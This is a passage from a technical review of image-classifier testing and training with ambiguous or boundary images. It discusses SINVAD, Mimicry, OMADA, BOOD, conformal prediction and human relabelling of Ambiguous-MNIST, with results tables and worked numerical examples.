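Step 4 relies on the decoder always producing an image of the requested class. Suppose the requested class is 4, the decoder produces a figure that people read as a 4 or a 9, and the classifier outputs 9. The loop counts a fault, although 9 is an acceptable answer. If the figure is clearly a 9, the loop counts a correct answer as a fault.

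Kang and colleagues argue that a decoder with a fixed class makes confusing images difficult to generate. That is probably true of most latent codes, but only about 0.33% of randomly generated MNIST digits counted as faults, so a few ambiguous digits could explain many of them. If 0.7% of the generated digits were evenly ambiguous and the classifier agreed with the requested class on half of those, ambiguous digits alone would account for all of the faults.

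Byun and colleagues knew that some of the apparent faults would be spurious, so they had a person judge whether each one had a valid image and label.

| Dataset and method | Images generated | Time | Apparent faults | Kept after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random codes | 300,256 | 5 min 42 s | 1,000 | 663 |
| MNIST, search | 3,324 | 17 min 50 s | 1,000 | 310 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random codes | 12,128 | 6 min 57 s | 1,000 | 687 |
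| Fashion-MNIST, search | 3,617 | 23 min 13 s | 1,000 | 542 |

The search replaces the random draw in step 2. It looks for codes whose images make the classifier uncertain, as measured with dropout, and a second term in its objective favours codes near the centre of the distribution. The search needed far fewer images than random drawing to reach 1,000 apparent faults, but more than two thirds of those on MNIST were invalid. Looking for high uncertainty evidently leads to images whose requested label is doubtful. Measuring the uncertainty also takes time. Including 1.7 seconds per image for the human check, each valid fault on MNIST took about nine seconds to find by search and three by random drawing.

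The check removed unrealistic images and wrong labels together, so the table doesn't show how many of the discarded images were ambiguous. It probably also missed some ambiguous images. Someone who sees a cross between a 4 and a 9 labeled 4 may well accept the label, because 4 is a reasonable reading. The 663 digits left on MNIST may therefore include some that the classifier also labeled reasonably.

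Another limit is that the decoder seems to produce digits that are easier to classify than handwritten ones. The classifier got 0.85% of real validation digits wrong, more than twice its rate of apparent faults on digits generated from random draws. The method also didn't reliably produce realistic images for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, or for a set of runway pictures.

### Which errors are worth fixing

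A tester needs both a boundary search and a set of ambiguous images because they provide different information. Where a boundary runs outside the band of ambiguous images, the classifier misclassifies some clear images. Weiss and colleagues point out that adding those clear images to the training data will improve the classifier, but adding ambiguous images may not.

Suppose that all images lie on a line from a clear 3 at position 0 to a clear 8 at position 10, with 100 test images per unit. Everybody reads the images below 4 as 3s and those above 6 as 8s. In between, the probability that an image at position s is an 8 rises steadily:

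P(8 | s) = (s − 4)/2.

The test labels follow these probabilities, so an image at 4.5 has the label 8 in a quarter of cases.

Classifier A switches from 3 to 8 at position 5. Between positions 4 and 5 it outputs 3, but on average 25 of the 100 labels are 8s, so it makes 25 errors. Between 5 and 6 it outputs 8 and makes another 25 errors where the label is 3. All 50 errors are on ambiguous images, and no classifier could be expected to make fewer.

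Classifier B's boundary is at 7, so it outputs 3 for all 200 ambiguous images and gets half of them wrong. It also outputs 3 for the 100 clear 8s between 6 and 7, which brings its errors to 200. Retraining on correctly labelled images from between 6 and 7 should move the boundary to the left and remove the 100 errors on clear images. Moving it further, to 5, would also remove 50 of the errors on ambiguous images. For the other 50, the tester can only check whether the classifier reports similar probabilities for both digits.

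Suppose a boundary search like SINVAD's runs on classifier B. If it starts from a clear 8 at position 9, it stops just below 7 with a clear 8 that B calls a 3, which is a real fault. If it starts from a clear 3 at position 1, it stops just above 7 with a clear 8 that B correctly calls an 8. A tool that assumes the original label still holds would report this correct answer as an error. On classifier A, both searches stop near 5, where either answer is acceptable.

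In all these cases the search returns an image to which the classifier gives nearly even probabilities, and the tester can't determine which case it is from the classifier's output alone. A set of ambiguous images made without the classifier would show that the ambiguous band runs from 4 to 6, so the boundary at 7 is a fault worth fixing and the one at 5 isn't.

Weiss and colleagues offer the argument as an illustration and don't measure how often boundaries lie away from the ambiguous images. Using it is harder than the example suggests, because real images don't lie on a line. A tester would need people to judge the boundary images, or enough ambiguous images that closely resemble them. The argument also applies only if ambiguous images exist between the two classes. Hardly any real object could be either trousers or a bag, so a boundary between those classes can run almost anywhere without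 causing an error. A search for that boundary will mostly return images that don't show a recognizable object.

### How often people reject generated tests

People's assessments of generated tests show how far the tools' assumptions hold. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) had 220 people assess the output of five generators. All searches on MNIST and SVHN started from the digit 5, and all searches on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, started from pizza. Each generator produced 100 misclassified images per digit dataset and 20 for ImageNet. Two people classified each image or said that it belonged to no class in the dataset.

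An image counted as valid if both people assigned it a class. Riccio and Tonella discarded images on which the two disagreed about validity. They then counted the valid images that people still assigned to the original class, which they call label preservation. Each cell below gives the percentage of valid images, then the percentage of those that kept their label.

| Generator | What it changes | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
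|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | pixels, strongly | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | pixels, slightly | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| SINVAD | latent code | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | early layers of a generative network | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | vector outline of the digit | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | – |

SINVAD's digits always looked like digits, but 42% no longer looked like a 5. Many searches seem to have started from a clear 5 and turned it into another digit before the classifier changed its answer. An engineer who trusted the original labels would count these cases as classifier errors, and retraining on the images with those labels would make the classifier worse.

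The 9% on SVHN means that six of 67 valid images kept their label. Some labels may have been lost because blurry house numbers are hard to read, since DLFuzz adds only slight noise and still kept just half of its labels. But DeepXplore kept 79%, so poor legibility can't explain most of the loss. The ImageNet figures for SINVAD are much weaker evidence, because the two assessors agreed on the validity of only ten of the 20 images and judged six of those valid, and because Riccio and Tonella had replaced the VAE with BigGAN, a larger generative network.

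The study also doesn't distinguish a changed digit from an ambiguous one, because each person had to choose a single class. If an image is evenly split between 5 and 6, two independent readers will choose the same digit half of the time, and their answers will then look like those for a clear image. With only two readers, nobody can tell from their answers that the image was ambiguous.

Riccio and Tonella also tested whether a program could replace the human assessors. Their two automatic validators rely on a VAE's reconstruction error, like the VAE supervisor that Weiss and colleagues tested. One comes from *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021), which proposed making generators maximise an image's density under a VAE as well as their usual objective, so that they would produce only valid tests. The validators agreed with people 78% of the time, but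 their mistakes show that how well a VAE reconstructs an image doesn't always match whether people can recognise it.

DeepJanus turned house numbers into black-and-white outlines, which look nothing like the photographs in SVHN. The validators accepted at most 1% of them, although people recognised 61%. On ImageNet, the validators accepted every image, including some of SINVAD's that people saw as incoherent patches of texture. Neither validator checks whether the label still holds, so neither would detect that a 5 had become a 6 or an ambiguous shape between the two.

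### Mimicry

SINVAD moves away from a starting image in whatever direction changes the prediction. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) presents Mimicry, a tool that searches for the boundary with one chosen class. Mimicry replaces the VAE with StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce images that a discriminator can't distinguish from real ones. StyleGAN has no encoder, so Mimicry generates its own starting images.

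StyleGAN turns random noise into an intermediate code w with several layers. The early layers mainly control shape and perspective, the middle ones texture, and the last ones colour. Mimicry uses them as follows:

1. Generate an image of the chosen class, and start again if the classifier gets it wrong.
2. Find the class to which the classifier gives the second-highest probability, and generate an image of that class.
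3. Mix the two codes layer by layer, w′ = κw₀ + (1 − κ)w₁, with a separate weight κ for each layer.
4. Use a genetic algorithm to find weights for which the classifier gives both classes nearly the same probability.

This is interpolation with a separate mixing proportion for each layer. The result can have almost the whole shape of one object and the colours of another, which a single mixing proportion wouldn't allow. If p₁ is the probability of the original class and p₂ is that of the rival class, the search minimises |p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂). For probabilities of 0.48 and 0.42, this is 0.067. The rival class can change during the search if another boundary is closer. The objective also has a term that favours unusual combinations of weights.

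Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry with SINVAD and DeepJanus on classifiers of the same design. They allowed 15,000 predictions per image and asked for ten boundary images per class. Mimicry's images came closest to an even split between two classes on every dataset, although its lead over SINVAD on MNIST wasn't statistically significant. The original class also dropped out of the classifier's top two less often with Mimicry. On CIFAR-10, this happened for 30% of SINVAD's images and none of Mimicry's. On ten ImageNet classes, it happened for 59% of SINVAD's and 7% of Mimicry's. Mimicry was much slower, taking about 79 seconds per digit compared with three for SINVAD.

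About 20 people per dataset then looked at ten images from each tool and selected every class they could recognise. The table gives the scores for the original class, the target class and any class at all.

| Dataset | Tool | Original class | Target class | Any class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Mimicry | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.97 |
| MNIST | SINVAD | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
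| Fashion-MNIST | Mimicry | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| SVHN | Mimicry | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mimicry | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet | Mimicry | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.71 |
| ImageNet | SINVAD | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.71 |

Weißl and colleagues add the scores for the original and target classes and call the sum boundary preservation, because it reflects whether an image shows elements of either class. For Mimicry's digits it is 0.88, the highest in the study. But ten digits that all look half like a 5 and half like a 6 would give about the same sum as a set of ten with five clear 5s and four clear 6s. The averages therefore can't show whether individual digits were ambiguous, but participants' answers to each image would, because they could select several classes.

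A low score for the target class may even help a tester who wants faults to fix. DeepJanus's digits were also near the classifier's boundary, though not as near as Mimicry's, and people mostly recognised the original digit in them. If nearly all readers see a 5 in an image that the classifier scores about equally as 5 and 6, the boundary runs through images that are not ambiguous to people. Mimicry's CIFAR-10 images show a similar pattern, with scores of 0.47 for the original class and 0.09 for the target, and are worth examining one by one.

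ImageNet gave the worst results. People recognised some class in 71% of cases, but mostly neither of the two intended ones. The ten classes include three kinds of shark, two kinds of ray, and a cock and a hen. Someone who can't tell an electric ray from a stingray will be unsure about even a perfect photograph of either, while an expert would not. This uncertainty is epistemic, so it can't be used to judge whether an image is truly ambiguous. Scores for unmodified photographs would have shown how much of the confusion came from the participants, but they rated only generated images.

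The two human studies also differ on SINVAD, whose MNIST images were 100% valid according to Riccio and Tonella and 79% valid here. Ten images per tool is a small sample, and Riccio and Tonella used only 5s as starting images, tested a different classifier and discarded images on which their two readers disagreed. A validity rate therefore applies only to a particular combination of generator, classifier and survey, and a tester can't assume it holds for a new classifier without asking people again.

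## Training on images from between the classes, as ambiguous examples or as outliers

Developers can also train a classifier on images from between the classes, but they must decide how to label each one. On-manifold adversarial data augmentation (OMADA), a method from 2019, gives an image between a 3 and an 8 a soft label that covers both digits. BOOD, a method from 2025, treats images made near a decision boundary as outliers that belong to no class.

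### OMADA and the path to another class

In *On-manifold Adversarial Data Augmentation Improves Uncertainty Calibration*, Patel, Beluch and colleagues (2019) train classifiers on realistic images of uncertain class to make them less overconfident. They use a generative adversarial network with an encoder and a decoder, and add a latent classifier that predicts an image's class from its code alone. Training all the networks together makes the codes of each class form a cluster.

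A random draw from the latent space would almost never land on the border between two clusters. OMADA gets there with an adversarial attack that changes the code instead of the image and is aimed at the latent classifier:

1. Encode a real training image to get a code z, and choose a target class.
2. Change the code by an amount δ, in up to 1,000 small steps, so as to reduce the loss −Σ yᵢ log Cᵢ(z + δ). Cᵢ is the probability that the latent classifier gives to class i, and yᵢ is 1 for the target class and 0 for the others.
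3. Pick codes along the path and decode them.
4. Label each decoded image with the latent classifier's probabilities for its code.

With a single target class, the loss is −log of the target's probability. Setting y to 0.5 for the digit 1 and 0.5 for the digit 8 instead targets the border between them, because the loss is then lowest where the latent classifier splits its probability evenly between the two.

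AmbiGuess avoids third classes by training one autoencoder per pair of classes, whereas OMADA encodes all classes together and relies on the loss to steer paths around third classes. Suppose a path from the 0s to the 1s reaches a code that the latent classifier rates 0.5 for 0, 0.4 for 3 and 0.1 for 1, giving a loss of 2.30. A straight line might continue into the cluster of 3s, where the probability of a 1 drops to 0.01 and the loss rises to 4.61. If the path instead turns towards a code rated 0.45 for 0, 0.45 for 1 and 0.1 for 3, the loss falls to 0.80. Gradient descent therefore favours the detour, and in an MNIST example from Patel and colleagues, the path goes around the 3s.

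A path can still pass through a third class, because the loss depends only on the target's probability. For example, it can cross the 3s if the probability of a 1 keeps rising on the way, say from 0.001 to 0.01. The soft label would then give most of its probability to 3, which is an advantage over a label that covers only the two endpoints.

Like the labels of AmbiGuess, these labels are extrapolations near a border, where few real images lie. Unlike the AmbiGuess discriminator, though, the latent classifier was trained to predict classes. Patel and colleagues show examples in which the labels suit the images, but they report no human ratings.

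### Calibration before and after

To measure how closely a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy, Patel and colleagues sort the test predictions by confidence, divide them into R groups of equal size and compute the adaptive calibration error:

ACE = (1/R) Σ |accuracy of group r − mean confidence of group r|.

The researchers trained four network designs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set of small photographs with 100 classes) and SVHN. Half of the images in every training batch were generated. OMADA gave a lower ACE than standard training for every combination of design and dataset, and on CIFAR-100 it reduced ACE by a factor of up to 9.8.

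For CIFAR-10, they also kept the generated images and changed the labels. The AUROC in this table measures how well a model distinguishes SVHN house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Label on the generated images | DenseNet: ACE | Accuracy | AUROC | Wide ResNet: ACE | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No generated images | 0.0319 | 92.8% | 0.908 | 0.0341 | 91.6% | 0.902 |
| Latent classifier's probabilities | 0.0138 | 94.5% | 0.925 | 0.0208 | 95.8% | 0.924 |
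| Most probable class only | 0.0058 | 93.7% | 0.891 | 0.0172 | 95.2% | 0.921 |
| 0.1 for each of the ten classes | 0.0260 | 93.9% | 0.968 | 0.0274 | 95.4% | 0.975 |

Calibration was best when each image was labeled with a single class, so most of the improvement can't come from teaching the network that an image may belong to two classes. Accuracy rose with all three kinds of label, which suggests that the images also helped simply as extra training data. By default, OMADA picks codes evenly along the whole path, and many of those near the ends presumably decode to clear images.

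The setup in the bottom row comes closest to training the network to answer "neither", and it improved the detection of house numbers considerably. But in a variant that favoured codes with high-entropy labels, equal labels did slightly better than soft labels on DenseNet (an AUROC of 0.979 against 0.974) and worse on Wide ResNet (0.935 against 0.983). Patel and colleagues conclude that the best label depends on the task.

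These results are for calibration on ordinary test images, so they don't show whether the network splits its probability correctly on an ambiguous one. If a developer only wants calibration on ordinary images, temperature scaling takes much less computation. It divides a trained network's raw scores by one number, chosen on held-out images. It mostly beat OMADA on CIFAR-10, but OMADA was as good or better on CIFAR-100.

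Patel and colleagues also compared OMADA with Mixup, which blends two images pixel by pixel and mixes their labels in the same proportion. One of their mixtures of a 5 and a 2 looks like an 8, and their encoder places it among the 8s, but Mixup's label gives 8 a probability of zero. OMADA's calibration error was lower than Mixup's throughout, by a factor of up to 5.9 on CIFAR-100. However, they ran Mixup with a setting that makes about four in five mixtures at least 90% one image, so the comparison provides little evidence about pixel blends near the halfway point.

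### BOOD and its outliers

Instead of better probabilities, Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, wanted a classifier that recognises images from outside its classes. Their method makes its own outliers for training:

1. Train an encoder whose features for an image lie close to a language model's code for the name of its class. A simple classifier then picks the class name whose code is most similar to the features.
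2. Push the features z of each training image away from its correct class y, using z ← z + 0.015 · sign(∇ loss(z, y)), and count the steps until the predicted class changes.
3. Keep the 5% of images that needed the fewest steps.
4. Push their features across the decision boundary and two steps further.
5. Put the result in place of the class name in a prompt for Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. This yields 100,000 images.
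6. Train a new classifier on the real images, with the generated ones as outliers.

Unlike OMADA, BOOD has no target class, so the features go wherever the loss for the correct class rises fastest.

The final training uses the energy score E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_k(x)), where f_k(x) is the raw score for class k before the softmax. Energy is low when at least one raw score is high. An extra loss term trains the network to separate real images from generated ones by their energy.

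The next table gives average results on several OOD datasets, such as textures and scenes. FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary images, so lower is better. VOS samples outliers as feature vectors and does not turn them into images. DreamOOD also uses a diffusion model, but it takes features from low-density regions rather than decision boundaries.

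| Method | CIFAR-100: FPR95 | AUROC | ImageNet-100: FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 80.2% | 0.765 | 48.1% | 0.900 |
| Energy, no outliers in training | 80.2% | 0.771 | 48.7% | 0.895 |
| VOS | 74.0% | 0.795 | 49.0% | 0.900 |
| DreamOOD | 40.3% | 0.902 | 38.8% | 0.920 |
| BOOD | 10.7% | 0.974 | 35.4% | 0.924 |

The large gain appears only on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes, BOOD is only slightly better than DreamOOD. On two harder sets, whose images resemble the training classes more closely, BOOD still accepted 65% of the outliers, compared with 67% for DreamOOD.

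The decision boundary also accounts for only part of the CIFAR-100 result of BOOD (boundary-based out-of-distribution data generation). When Liao and colleagues added random noise to the features instead of pushing them across the boundary, FPR95 was 19.0%, already less than half of DreamOOD's.

In another control, they decoded the features closest to the boundary without pushing them across, so the images labelled as outliers were in effect images of the known classes. FPR95 rose to 99.6% and the AUROC fell to 0.08, which means the detector nearly always ranked real CIFAR-100 photographs as more outlying than the OOD images.

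### Two borders and the gap between classes

The decision boundaries between known classes are different from the outer border that separates all of those classes from everything else, though Liao and colleagues often write as if they were the same. An ambiguous MNIST digit, for example, is near the boundary between two classes but well inside the outer border. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) targets the outer border directly and uses an OOD detector to guide the image generator.

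Whether an image at the decision boundary is "either" or "neither" depends on how often real members of the two classes look like that, compared with outliers. Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, describe test data as a mixture of the known classes and an unknown outlier class. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an image with measurement z is an outlier:

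P(neither | z) = ε e(z) / [π₁ f₁(z) + π₂ f₂(z) + ε e(z)].

Here f₁ and f₂ are the densities of the two classes, e is the density of the outliers, and π₁, π₂ and ε are their shares of the test data.

Suppose one measurement z captures everything that distinguishes class A from class B, and z is normally distributed with variance 1 within each class. The two classes are equally common. Outliers make up 1% of the images, and their z values are spread evenly from −10 to 10.

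| Centres of A and B | z | P(A) | P(B) | P(neither) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 and 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| −3 and 3 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| −5 and 5 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| −5 and 5 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| −5 and 5 | 3 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

A classifier that knows only A and B gives each a probability of 0.5 at z = 0, however far apart the classes are, so a developer can't use its output to choose a label there. With the centres at −3 and 3, the right label is an equal split between A and B at the boundary, and B just past it. With the wider gap, almost all images at the boundary and for some distance on either side are outliers.

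People write digits that fall between 3 and 8, so the correct label for a blend of the two is "ambiguous", as in OMADA. Training the network to treat these blends as outliers would make it reject unclear handwriting when it should name both digits. Trousers and bags have no such overlap, so the correct label for their blends is "outlier". The correct label for a blend therefore depends on its pair of classes.

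BOOD doesn't distinguish ambiguous images from outliers, and its selection may even favour the wrong pairs of classes. The 5% of images closest to a boundary probably belong mostly to classes that resemble each other, and CIFAR-100 has several of those, such as maple and oak trees. An image between these two may look like a tree that is hard to identify. The results would hardly reveal such a mistake, because FPR95 allows the detector to reject 5% of ordinary images, which could include many of the unclear ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a test that would be more informative, though they did not apply it to BOOD. Scores based on a classifier's outputs separated ordinary ImageNet photographs that fit several labels from photographs of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

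Further past the boundary, OMADA's label changes with the code until it becomes the target class, while BOOD's label stays "outlier" however far the features move. Liao and colleagues tried zero to five extra steps and found that two worked best. They observed that with more steps, the images turn into another class or no longer belong to any class.

BOOD's steps may also be large enough to take many features out of every class. Each feature is a vector of 768 numbers, and one step changes nearly all of them by 0.015, so the step has a length of about 0.42. If the features have length 1, as they do when the encoder is trained, two extra steps could easily move a feature to where no real image lies. The outlier label would then be right, but the image would not come from between two classes in any useful sense.

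*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026) largely avoids the problem by not aiming at class boundaries. The method starts from the average features of a class and moves in a direction where the training features hardly vary. It stops where the distance score lies between the 95th and 99th percentiles of scores for held-out images. If the features of 3s and 8s differ horizontally and vary little vertically, such an outlier lies above or below one of the two clusters instead of between them.

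### How one network can learn both answers

With only two classes, an image that could be either class and an image of an unknown object get the same label, 0.5 for each class. With ten digits the labels differ, since an image that could be a 3 or an 8 gets 0.5 for each of those digits and an unknown object gets 0.1 for every digit. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) describes a network that can represent the difference even with two classes, because it outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is. The distribution has one parameter α_c per class, and the predicted probability of class c is α_c divided by the sum of all the parameters.

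Parameters of 50 and 50 predict an even split, and the distribution is concentrated around it, with a standard deviation of 0.05. This output represents high confidence that the image is ambiguous. Parameters of 1 and 1 also predict an even split, but every split from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, and the standard deviation is 0.29. Malinin and Gales train the network to output this flat distribution for OOD images.

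Energy can serve the same purpose. Raw scores of 5 and 5 give the same softmax probabilities as scores of 0 and 0, but their energies are −5.69 and −0.69. A network could therefore learn from OMADA's images that a digit between a 3 and an 8 has two probable classes and low energy, and from BOOD's images that a cross between trousers and a bag has high energy. The two kinds of training conflict only when they use the same image, or images that the network can't tell apart.

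### What to expect from a classifier under test

A test set from between the classes also needs to distinguish ambiguous images from outliers. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) call it ambiguity rejection when a system gives no answer because it can't decide between classes, and novelty rejection when it gives no answer because the input is unlike the training data. A system that only reports "rejected" doesn't show which reason applies. *Set-valued classification* (2021) explains that such a rejection can mean either that several classes are possible or that none is.

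Conformal prediction gives a set of classes instead of a single answer. For each class, it computes a p-value, the share of known examples that are at least as unusual as the new image would be if it belonged to that class. The set contains every class whose p-value is above a chosen level ε. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) treats a set of two classes as an ambiguity rejection and an empty set as a novelty rejection.

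The set depends on ε as well as on the image. For example, if a blend has p-values of 0.20 for 3 and 0.15 for 8, the set contains both digits at ε = 0.05, only the 3 at ε = 0.17, and neither at ε = 0.25. The tester should fix ε before running the test. The method guarantees that the set contains the true class with probability 1 − ε only if the new images come from the same distribution as the known examples. Synthetic blends don't, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

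For each image, the test set could store the expected set of classes:

| Image | Expected set | Correct response | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 3 and 8 | 3 and 8 | split probability or ambiguity rejection | novelty rejection |
| Between trousers and a bag | empty | novelty rejection | split probability |
| Past the boundary, clearly an 8 | 8 | 8 | any rejection |

The AUROCs for supervisors on AmbiGuess images don't reflect these distinctions, because any high score on a blend counts as a success. A detector trained with BOOD might reject every blend of 3 and 8 as an outlier and still get an AUROC near 1.

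## How people label Ambiguous-MNIST

A tester has to know what people see in a blended digit to judge a classifier's response to it. The soft labels of Ambiguous-MNIST come from an ensemble of five classifiers, so they don't record what people see. Pavlovic and colleagues showed part of the set to people and compared the answers with those labels.

### The survey

The researchers relabelled 2,484 images from Ambiguous-MNIST and about 3,000 from MNIST. To cover the whole range of difficulty, they trained a small network on each dataset and recorded how much probability it gave to each image's label during training. Images counted as easy if this probability stayed high, hard if it stayed low, and ambiguous if it fluctuated in between. The researchers sampled from all three groups but required at least 150 easy images of each digit for training, so at least 1,500 of the 1,738 Ambiguous-MNIST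 training images must have been easy for the network. Most of the sample is therefore easy by this measure, but its disagreement rates still don't apply to the whole dataset.

The 480 annotators, from the United States, France and Germany, judged about 70 images each, or about six judgements per image. An appendix gives the number of annotators as 160, possibly the number per country, but the total of roughly 33,600 judgements fits 480.

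For each image, annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. Pavlovic and colleagues chose this format because people who may tick any number of boxes tend to stop at the first plausible one, and because people are bad at stating their uncertainty as a number. Three clean digits served as attention checks, and annotators who misread any of them were excluded. The researchers had expected Americans and Europeans to differ over digits such as 1 and 7, but found no notable regional differences.

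### From answers to a soft label

Each annotator's "yes" and "unsure" answers are converted to probabilities that add up to 1, and the soft label is the average over all annotators. One version of the labels weights both answers equally, and the other counts "unsure" as half a "yes". If an annotator rejects all ten digits, the full probability goes to an eleventh class, "not a digit".

Suppose six people judge a blend of a 4 and a 9. Their answers here are invented.

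| Annotator | Digits not rejected | Equal weights | "Unsure" counts half |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes to 4 | 4: 1 | 4: 1 |
| B | yes to 4 | 4: 1 | 4: 1 |
| C | yes to 4, unsure about 9 | 4: 0.5, 9: 0.5 | 4: 0.67, 9: 0.33 |
| D | yes to 9 | 9: 1 | 9: 1 |
| E | unsure about 4 and 9 | 4: 0.5, 9: 0.5 | 4: 0.5, 9: 0.5 |
| F | none | not a digit: 1 | not a digit: 1 |
| Soft label | | 4: 0.50, 9: 0.33, not a digit: 0.17 | 4: 0.53, 9: 0.31, not a digit: 0.17 |

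The majority label is 4 in both versions. The weights make little difference because each person's probabilities have to add up to 1, which cancels the halving for annotator E. The halving would also cancel for someone who is unsure about the 4 and rejects everything else, so that person would give 4 a probability of 1, just as a confident reader would. Pavlovic and colleagues therefore also record the share of annotators who answered "unsure" at least once, which is two out of six here.

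*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when expert annotators keep disagreeing, the share who choose each class estimates P(c | x) far better than any single vote. Nearly every adult is an expert at reading digits, so a human soft label is probably the closest available measure of a digit's true ambiguity.

### Where the annotators disagreed

| | MNIST | Ambiguous-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
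| Images with full agreement | 60.37% | 19.48% |
| Images with any disagreement | 39.63% | 80.52% |
| Images whose most common label changed | about 3% | about 33% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.973 | 0.835 |
| Average share of annotators unsure at least once | 14.2% | 41.8% |

All six annotators agreed on the label for 19.48% of Ambiguous-MNIST images, so these images were not ambiguous to them. Some may still be slightly unclear. If 90% of all readers would see a 3 in an image, six annotators will all choose 3 53% of the time. They would all agree only 3% of the time on an image that splits readers evenly between two digits.

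Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with what chance would produce:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the share of differing pairs among answers to the same image, and D_e is the share to expect if answers were unrelated to the images. With ten equally common digits, D_e is about 0.9. An alpha of 0.835 then means that about 15% of pairs differ, and 0.973 means about 2%.

Annotators disagreed on 80% of the images, yet only 15% of pairs of answers differ, because alpha includes only answers that name exactly one digit. When one of six annotators names a different digit, five of the fifteen possible pairs differ. If this had happened on every disputed image, at least 27% of pairs would differ. So on many disputed images, nobody named a different digit, but at least one person accepted several digits or none. Someone who accepts both 4 and 9 gives direct evidence that the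 image is ambiguous, whereas a split vote may come from people who are each sure of their own reading. But one hesitant annotator out of six is enough to make an image disputed, so the 80.52% includes many images that most people would find fairly clear.

People took longer to label Ambiguous-MNIST images with more mixed soft labels (a rank correlation of 0.45). Random clicking would not produce this pattern, so carelessness doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

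When the human majority chooses a different label from the ensemble's, the ensemble isn't always wrong. If an image is evenly split between 4 and 9, the two labels will differ about half the time, and both are defensible. Finding the ensemble's real mistakes requires images on which people agree.

### Training on synthetic and human labels

Pavlovic and colleagues trained three small networks on the Ambiguous-MNIST images with different labels, repeated each run six times, and tested the networks on 373 other images from the set. The following figures are for LeNet, the most accurate of the three. Each cell gives the result for images with full agreement, then for disputed images. The human soft labels used here count "unsure" as half.

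| Labels used in training | Accuracy on synthetic labels | Accuracy on human majority labels | Divergence from human soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 89.58% / 88.00% | 77.71% / 56.26% | 0.529 / 1.612 |
| Human majority | 78.13% / 56.83% | 92.50% / 60.69% | 0.266 / 0.905 |
| Human soft labels | 80.21% / 59.39% | 96.46% / 65.07% | 0.262 / 0.479 |

On disputed images, a LeNet trained on synthetic labels matched the synthetic labels 88.00% of the time and the human majority labels 56.26% of the time. A LeNet trained on human majority labels matched the synthetic labels 56.83% of the time. Some of this gap is harmless, because many disputed images have two acceptable answers.

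The images on which all annotators agreed are more worrying. The LeNet trained on human soft labels matched the annotators on 96.46% of them but matched the synthetic labels on only 80.21%. So for at least 16% of these images, the synthetic label gave the highest probability to a digit that no annotator chose, which makes the label wrong by human judgment. This estimate rests on only 70 to 80 test images. The disagreement filter would miss such errors if all five networks made the same mistake.

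The right-hand column of the table is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P_human(c) log [P_human(c) / P_model(c)],

which is zero when the network's probabilities match the human soft label. Suppose people are evenly split between two digits. With natural logarithms, a network that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 has a divergence of 0.51, and one that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 has a divergence of 1.61. Training on synthetic labels gave an average of 1.612 on disputed images, about as bad as near certainty about a digit that only half of the readers see. Training on human soft labels reduced it to 0.479.

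Part of the 1.612 divergence may come from the eleventh class, "not a digit". The synthetic labels never use this class, so a network trained on them learns to give it almost no probability. The divergence is therefore large for every image that an annotator labeled "not a digit".

### Why synthetic labels are easier to fit

An ensemble of LeNets produced the synthetic labels, so a small network can represent the rule behind them. To score well, it only has to reproduce the ensemble's labels, including the mistakes. Its accuracy of 88% shows that it learned to do this. If the ensemble was confident about a digit that people find doubtful, the new network will learn the same confidence, because its training data doesn't record where people hesitate.

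Human majority labels are also harder to predict because a majority vote of six readers is noisy. Suppose 60% of all readers see a 4 in an image and 40% see a 9. Among six readers, 4 gets the majority in 54% of cases, 9 gets it in 18%, and the rest are ties. If ties are broken at random, even a perfect network that always answers 4 would be wrong about 32% of the time. An accuracy of 65.07% on disputed images may therefore be close to the best possible, and the gap between 65% and 88% is weak evidence of which labels are better.

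Pavlovic and colleagues also measured how a network's confidence in an image's label relates to the doubt annotators expressed. For LeNet, the rank correlation was −0.67 after training on human soft labels, −0.44 with human majority labels and −0.08 with synthetic ones. These figures come from the training images, so the −0.67 partly reflects the soft labels LeNet was trained on. The −0.08 is more informative because it suggests that the synthetic labels contain hardly any information about which digits people find doubtful.

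### What six judgements can settle

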